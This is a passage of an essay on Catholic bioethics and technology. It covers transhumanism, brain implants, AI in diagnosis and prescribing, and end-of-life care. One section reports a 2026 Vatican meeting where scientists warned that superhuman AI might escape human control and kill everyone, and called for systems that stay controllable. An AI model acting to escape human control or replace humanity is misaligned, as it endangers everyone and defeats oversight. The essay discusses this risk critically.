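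Francis never named transhumanism in the address. His argument works best against people who hope to copy a mind into a computer. The futurist Ray Kurzweil expects humans and machines to merge, and Catholic News Agency's *CNA Explains* mentions hopes that AI will make it possible to preserve and transfer consciousness. The argument works less well against a surgeon who adds a device to a living patient, since she can do so without believing that the patient is nothing but data.

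The International Theological Commission names both movements and is much harsher. Its members say transhumanism expresses a presumption "both naive and arrogant", and they call posthumanism a form of escapism that starts by devaluing the human. They approved the text unanimously and Leo XIV approved its publication, but the commission is advisory and its documents do not bind Catholics as an encyclical does.

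The charge of naivety fits some transhumanists better than others. Bostrom, for example, expects hazards and writes that "not all change is progress." Another of the theologians' criticisms is harder to answer. They say that dreams of self-improvement rest on an individualistic view of the person and on trust in science alone, while markets and the pursuit of profit often shape what happens to real people.

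The same theologians sympathise with the desire behind transhumanism and posthumanism. The International Theological Commission says that wanting to go beyond one's present condition belongs to human nature. It considers this desire good when it opens people to something greater, but not when it means replacing or suppressing the human. The theologians describe the good form with *transumanar* ("to pass beyond the human"), a verb Dante coined in the *Paradiso*, which they understand as an effect of union with God. Because the Church promises eternal life, it can hardly object to the wish to escape death. It objects to the idea that people could achieve this themselves, an objection that will persuade only those who expect eternal life from God.

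### One implant, two users

Palazzani's own example, the brain-computer interface, allows a closer test. The device turns electrical signals from the brain into commands for a machine. In one common kind, a surgeon places fine electrodes in the part of the brain that controls movement. When the patient tries to move a paralyzed hand, neurons near the electrodes fire, and software trained to recognize the pattern moves a cursor.

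Transhumanists and their critics can agree about the case of Noland Arbaugh, who was paralysed from the shoulders down in a swimming accident and received the first implant from Elon Musk's company Neuralink in January 2024. Catholic News Agency calls it heartening to hear how easily he can now reach the people he loves and study neuroscience.

Suppose a healthy programmer asks for the same device to work faster. She would run the same risk of bleeding and infection as Arbaugh but gain very little, because she can already use a mouse with her hands. A surgeon could refuse her on ordinary medical grounds. The dispute of principle begins with a future device that is safe and does what her hands and brain cannot, such as giving her perfect recall of everything she reads.

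Doctors could define treatment as restoring what is normal for the species and enhancement as exceeding it. This separates Arbaugh's case from the programmer's but gives odd results elsewhere. The American philosopher Norman Daniels discussed two boys who will both grow to about 160 centimetres, one because a brain tumour has left him with too little growth hormone and the other because his parents are short. Only the first boy is ill, but both will face the same difficulties because of their height. Arbaugh's implant could also become an enhancement, without further surgery, if new software let him work faster than any typist.

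Palazzani told the press conference that blurring the line between therapy and enhancement is a basic feature of these technologies. There are still clear cases on either side of that line, and it may help an insurer decide what to pay for, but it is too weak to support a ban. Her other test, whether a change is invasive and irreversible, is more useful because it concerns the danger to the particular patient. A headset that the programmer can take off at night would pass easily.

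The appeal to human nature does not settle the programmer's case either. If dignity does not depend on abilities, as Catholics hold, she would keep hers whatever surgeons put in her head. This gives Catholics a firmer reason than Bostrom has for saying that an enhanced human being has dignity. They disagree with him about beings built from scratch, like Ishiguro's synthetic generation. Bostrom thinks a being's origin is irrelevant to its dignity, while the International Theological Commission describes human dignity as a free gift that nobody constructs or acquires.

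If the implant cannot take away a healthy user's dignity, critics have to show that it would wrong her in some other way, as torture wrongs people without lowering their worth. Catholic News Agency suggests two possibilities, the loss of mental privacy and the manipulation of thoughts. A company that could read or influence her thoughts would have the kind of tool for control that worries Pegoraro. But the company could do the same to Arbaugh, so the danger is a reason for strict rules about the data from every implant and gives no special reason to refuse healthy users.

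Francis and Palazzani also value limits in themselves, but although Arbaugh's injury may have brought out great kindness in the people around him, nobody would leave him paralysed for the sake of it. The International Theological Commission allows for this, telling people neither to deny their fragility nor to resign themselves to all of it. A more careful version of the claim is that people need *some* limits, above all death, for their choices to matter. The British philosopher Bernard Williams argued in 1973 that an endless life would eventually become unbearably tedious. If he was right, that is a reason not to live for ever, but not a reason to refuse thirty more healthy years or a better memory.

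An implant would not free anyone from depending on others, either. The American firm Second Sight stopped supporting its artificial retinas around 2020, leaving several hundred blind people with implants it would no longer repair. The programmer would be in the same position if her supplier went out of business.

More patients should get the implant, but its use for enhancement can cause problems whether few or many people have access. If only rich programmers can afford perfect recall, they will pull further ahead. If everyone can afford it, a programmer who does not want brain surgery may have to choose between the operation and her job. The argument from free choice works well for the first person who wants the implant, but badly for the last one, who gives in because all her rivals have it. Bostrom says social problems call for social remedies, but his examples, tolerance and education,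 would not help her much. The objection applies mainly to enhancements that are valuable because they give people an advantage over others, unlike resistance to disease, which is still valuable when everyone has it.

### The meeting of 30 October 2026

People could also go beyond the human without altering anyone, by building machines that surpass and replace humans. On 30 October 2026, Pegoraro's Academy discussed the future of AI with scientists who want to prevent this. It partnered with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology. The Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* (2026) describes the meeting as a chance for the Vatican's AI commission to engage with experts.

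Catholic Culture's *MIT physics professor hails Vatican’s ‘strong moral leadership’ on AI* quotes three participants. Max Tegmark, the physicist who chairs the institute, said heads of leading AI companies had predicted that AI would be in charge and that humans would be the first species to design its own descendants. He hoped the Vatican could help steer development onto a "pro-human path". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, said developers were trying to build superhuman machines while admitting there was a good chance that success would kill everyone. He wanted them to turn to systems "guaranteed to remain under control". Pegoraro said, more mildly, that scientists, institutions and the Church start from different points of view but all ask how to keep AI at the service of the person and the common good.

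All of them deny that the outcome is already fixed. In *Report from the Vatican*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) recounts agreeing with Russell at the meeting that the current path is untenable, and with another speaker, Valérie Pisano, that people mistake it for the only path. Leo XIV likewise told the group that the future of AI depends on human choices.

Tegmark has human cloning in mind as a precedent. At an earlier Vatican forum, Catholic News Service reported, he said that cloning could have made a great deal of money, but that the Church came out against it and it is now illegal everywhere. "Everywhere" is too strong, since the United States has no federal ban on cloning a human being, but the taboo has held well. Superhuman AI is much harder to give up, because governments and companies expect power from it as well as money.

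The members of this common front have different reasons for their objections. Russell is concerned with safety. A machine with no body, feelings or conscience could still kill people, so his argument doesn't depend on Pegoraro's account of the person. If researchers found a way to guarantee that superhuman machines would obey, his stated objection would no longer apply. Tegmark's might not either, since McLellan reports that at that earlier forum he wanted the Church to call for a pause at least until someone worked out how to control such systems. *Quo vadis, humanitas?* would still rule out using obedient machines to replace humanity, even painlessly and by popular vote, because it treats replacement itself as wrong.

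Transhumanists can share the scientists' fear without accepting the theologians' objection. Bostrom defended posthumans in his 2005 essay, where he already demanded that anyone who launches a superintelligence first make a strong case for its safety. Neither Tegmark's statement nor Russell's rules out the programmer's implant.

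## Technology for the whole person in medicine and care

Most people will encounter AI as patients long before anyone offers them an implant, and Pegoraro has applied his idea of the person most fully in medicine. In his lecture in Mexico, he identified three uses of AI that affect the person especially closely: large collections of health data, the care of old people and the early detection of disease. He welcomed all three but saw a danger in each.

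### Data, old age and early diagnosis

Pegoraro said little about the benefits of health data beyond how quickly AI can combine them and offer solutions. He said more about ownership, consent, storage and the risk that someone will use the data for a different purpose. He also feared that technology would lead to human beings being valued for the "production of a constant flow of data". People who rarely see a doctor leave few records, so software trained on records will have the least data about them, though they may need help most.

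In the care of old people, Pegoraro approved of the goals of longer life and less physical and mental disability, but he feared the loss of what he called, after a Japanese doctor named Takai, the "human touch". A robot that lifts care home residents out of bed, for example, would spare the nurses' backs, and some residents would prefer it to being lifted by a stranger. But a widow whose only conversation of the morning was with the nurse who lifted her would lose that conversation if the nurse stopped coming. Pegoraro said that machines should support the relationship between doctor and patient, not replace it, and the point applies even more to nurses. Whether the robot is good or bad for residents could depend on how the home's manager uses the hours it saves.

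Pegoraro credited AI with finding cancers early enough to change how doctors treat them, but he feared that doctors would break the patient up into "mini-problems" and lose sight of his psychological and spiritual needs. For example, three programs might flag a spot on an old man's lung, his heart rhythm and his blood sugar. Each alarm is correct and leads to a referral, but none of the specialists asks why he stopped eating after his wife died. Early detection can also cause harm itself. In South Korea, diagnoses of thyroid cancer rose about fifteenfold between 1993 and 2011 as clinics offered cheap ultrasound scans, yet deaths barely changed, so surgeons probably removed many thyroids that would never have caused trouble.

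Hospitals, however, divided care by organ long before AI. A system that reads the whole record might give a more complete picture of an elderly patient than three busy specialists do, provided the record includes facts about his life, such as his wife's death.

### The rules for doctors of November 2025

Pegoraro turned these worries into rules in the statement he signed with Bernard Ars, president of the International Federation of Catholic Medical Associations (FIAMC). They wrote it for a congress that FIAMC and the Academy held in Rome from 10 to 12 November 2025. The Holy See Press Office's *AI and Medicine, the challenge of Human Dignity* (2025) announced 26 speakers and a final document for the congress.

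Pegoraro and Ars's main rule is that AI must stay subordinate to the physician's clinical reasoning. Quoting *Antiqua et nova*, they write in the Vatican statement that people should never delegate treatment decisions to AI. In 2023 Pegoraro had been less strict, asking that dignity remain central even when the decision is "automatic, and delegated to artificial intelligence". Pegoraro and Ars also warn doctors not to let impressive results hypnotize them into handing over too much to AI.

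Doctors should be able to understand and explain how a system reached its recommendation. Applied strictly, this requirement would rule out much of existing medicine. Psychiatrists have prescribed lithium for decades because trials show that it works, without fully knowing how. An explanation matters more when a doctor has to notice that a system is wrong about her patient. Pegoraro and Ars seem to have this situation in mind, because they fear that opaque systems will lead doctors to lose their skills and pass on their responsibility.

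They ask doctors to watch for bias in systems trained on incomplete data and to press for data that represent everyone. They are more favorable to data sharing than Pegoraro was in Mexico, describing it as a way for patients to contribute to the common good, as long as patients share their data freely. They also say doctors have a duty to warn patients about using chatbots as psychological advisers.

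When something goes wrong, they want to distinguish the doctor who misused a system from the hospital that set it up and the company that made it. They don't say how to divide the blame when a careful doctor follows a plausible but wrong recommendation, which will probably happen often.

Finally, they say AI must not widen the gap between rich and poor places. This can conflict with their main rule, because in a district with hardly any doctors, a patient who has to wait for a doctor's decision may never get one.

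### When the machine is right more often

The drawbacks of reserving decisions to doctors were easy to ignore while doctors were better at making them. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier version of the study, explains the method. The researchers turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step exercises. The doctor or the AI chooses which questions to ask, which tests to order, and when to commit to a diagnosis. A separate language model answers from the case file. MAI-DxO coordinates a simulated panel of clinical experts and revises its working diagnosis as results arrive, according to The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026).

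MAI-DxO found the expected diagnosis in 83% of these cases, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians scored 22% without textbooks or online references and 36% with them. On more typical emergency cases, the AI scored 80% and physicians scored 47%.

Suppose a doctor makes the final decision in 100 of the hard cases. If she accepts every answer the machine gives, 83 patients get the right diagnosis and her approval has changed nothing. If she overrules the machine in 20 cases, she helps only if she is right in more of them than it was. If those 20 are typical, the machine would have been right in about 17 and she will be right in about 7, so about ten fewer patients get a correct diagnosis. A good doctor may do better by overruling the machine only where it looks weakest, but that needs testing. Without such a test, anyone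 who defends the veto has to be able to justify it to those ten patients.

Utah has begun to test AI prescribing without a doctor's prior approval, in an area where mistakes are less dangerous. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health writes first prescriptions for acne, starting at $4.99 a month. It can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample, so many later patients may use a prescription that no doctor has looked at.

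The pilot breaks Pegoraro's main rule but meets several of his other demands. Utah's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) runs for twelve months and forbids Nolla to sell patients' data. It also bars the company from using its terms of service to escape liability for harm from the AI's outputs, which is clearer than anything Pegoraro and Ars wrote about blame. The pilot's low price also helps people who cannot afford a dermatologist.

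The Pope's standard is looser than that of Pegoraro and Ars, so he would not have to object to the last stage in Utah, though they would. In his October address, Leo XIV said that decisions about human life, freedom and the use of force must stay under effective, informed and responsible human control. Prescribing acne cream is hardly such a decision, and a weekly check might count as control anyway. Leo also quoted his encyclical's claim that justice today includes access to the benefits of innovation, which it lists with care first.

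One reply on their behalf is that a patient needs someone who is responsible for the decision. Under Utah's contract, a company can take legal responsibility without a doctor signing each prescription, but the contract does not give the patient someone who knows her and will explain a mistake to her in person.

Another reply is that patients need doctors who can still catch the machine's errors. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 that doctors at four Polish centres who had got used to AI in colonoscopy found precancerous growths in 22% of the examinations they did without it, down from 28% before AI was introduced. The study was observational, so something else, such as a heavier workload, may have contributed. It supports the fear that doctors lose skills when they use AI, but it also counts against relying on a doctor's veto, because doctors who have lost the skill are poorly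 placed to supervise the machine.

The scores from Microsoft's study are also a poor guide to what would happen on a ward. The researchers compared the AI with individual physicians, not with the teams of specialists who would normally handle such cases, and they did not measure treatment or patients' health. Dominic King, who leads Microsoft AI's health unit, criticised older tests, saying "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary." But his own system got its answers from a case file, whereas a frightened patient may forget a symptom or hide how much he drinks. Microsoft plans to have real patients talk to MAI-DxO at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, and to compare its assessments with those of physicians.

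A doctor who checks an AI's work also needs to know what else the illness might be. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* reports a 2025 test of 21 general-purpose models on 29 standard cases. Every model got the final diagnosis right more than 90% of the time but was poor at listing other possible diagnoses.

Even a perfect diagnosis would not determine the treatment. Of two women of 85 with the same cancer, one may reasonably choose surgery and the other a few quiet months at home. Neither an AI nor a doctor should make that choice for them. The passage that Pegoraro and Ars quote from *Antiqua et nova* reserves treatment decisions to "the human person", which fits the patient at least as well as the physician. Pegoraro and Ars could therefore let AI lead in diagnosis, where it is more often right, and still insist that people decide on treatment.

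### Care and cure

Pegoraro and Ars fear that AI's successes will gradually lead people to see medicine as only a technique for curing disease and forget that it is also "a deep human relation of care". Care, as they describe it, includes a kind gesture, a tender look and time given without regard to efficiency or profit, and it continues when no treatment can help. They give this a religious basis by calling the patient a mystery who reveals Christ. Some of the language is probably Ars's, since FIAMC's *International Congress* (2025) quotes him five months earlier as saying that the human being is not "the object of a problem to be solved". That remark is close to Pegoraro's own complaint about mini-problems.

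Doctors often fall short of this ideal, and machines can imitate parts of it. In a 2025 review of 15 studies, Alastair Howcroft and colleagues found that people usually rated chatbots' written answers to patients as more empathetic than health professionals' answers. However, Matan Rubin and colleagues found the same year that people valued identical replies less when they believed an AI had written them. Apparently, people want a reply that another person has made the effort to write, as well as the right words. This supports Pegoraro's view of care, but it doesn't help patients whose doctors have no time.

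None of this requires doctors to make the diagnosis themselves. A hospital could have AI diagnose patients and let its doctors spend the time saved sitting with them. But it could also use that time to book more patients, and Pegoraro's rule about who decides would not prevent that.

### Autonomy and the end of life

Pegoraro's view of dying also centers on care that continues after cure has failed. He told Catholic News Service that the Church opposes overtreatment, meaning aggressive treatment that brings the patient more suffering than help, and supports palliative care, which relieves pain and other suffering. The Church also rejects euthanasia, in which a doctor deliberately ends the patient's life. Catholics may therefore switch off a ventilator that has become a useless burden, but may not give a lethal injection. When the interviewer asked about food and fluids for people in a vegetative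 state, Pegoraro said that there are "no ready-made solutions" and that doctor, patient and family have to keep talking.

Pegoraro sets these choices within global bioethics, so he considers a patient's living conditions as well as the bedside decision. A man who asks for death because he cannot reach a hospice is choosing less freely than one who has turned down hospice care. This approach also looks beyond the debates of rich countries. For the Academy's 2026 assembly on health systems, Pegoraro promised examples from five continents and noted that many people lack water, food and basic care.

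Pegoraro sees autonomy as relational, so he thinks a request to die also concerns the people around the patient. Supporters of assisted dying can accept that. A woman might talk for months with her husband, children and doctor and still ask for the drug, with their blessing. Her relationships give the others good reason to listen and to offer her something better, but they do not show that she is wrong. To show that, Pegoraro needs the Church's further premise that nobody may deliberately end an innocent human life, including their own.

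Stefano Fontana, an Italian Catholic writer, thinks Pegoraro fails to state that premise. Italy's Constitutional Court had opened the way to assisted suicide under certain conditions and called for a law. In July 2025, days before parliament debated one, Pegoraro told the newspaper *La Repubblica* that assisted suicide is "always a defeat" for the patient, the family, medicine and society. He also said that a pluralist society needs dialogue and compromise on how to protect sick people and offer them good palliative care. Fontana (2025), in *Suicidio assistito, con Pegoraro alla PAV prosegue la linea Paglia*, admits that Pegoraro condemns assisted suicide but finds the condemnation half hidden and not based on any absolute principle. He objects that Pegoraro takes the court's conditions for granted, and argues that seeking dialogue just before the debate means accepting an unjust law in advance.

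When he took office, Pegoraro answered the Academy's critics in general, telling Religion News Service that criticism is "unavoidable" on such delicate topics and that the Academy follows papal teaching. That teaching partly supports both men. In *Evangelium vitae* (1995), John Paul II wrote that a Catholic legislator who cannot overturn an abortion law may support proposals to limit its harm if their absolute opposition to abortion is well known. Seeking the least bad law is therefore not always the surrender Fontana suggests it is. But the condition makes his complaint about tone serious, because someone can accept a necessary measure and still call it a defeat, as a surgeon might with an amputation.

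Leo XIV connected the two fields in June 2026, in an audience with the Jérôme Lejeune Foundation. ABC Color's *León XIV* (2026) quotes him as saying that a doctor should never decide on the life of an embryo or an old person on the basis of laboratory algorithms. In Catholic teaching, a doctor who chose to end that life without any algorithm would be just as wrong. Both fields share the same idea of the person, in which a frail patient's worth does not depend on how a program, a doctor or even the patient rates it. However, this idea leads to different kinds of rule. Pegoraro wants people to keep making the decisions when AI is used, while the teaching on euthanasia forbids anyone to decide to end a patient's life. Someone who agrees that every patient has equal worth can accept his rules for AI and still think that a patient may choose when to die.

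Software that predicts death raises both issues. Christopher Manz and colleagues reported in 2020 that cancer doctors talked to more patients about their wishes after the researchers sent the doctors reminders and lists of patients the software had identified as most likely to die within six months. Pegoraro could welcome this, because it helps doctors offer palliative care in time and leaves the conversation to them. He would presumably condemn an insurer that used the same prediction to stop paying for treatment the patient still wanted and could benefit from.
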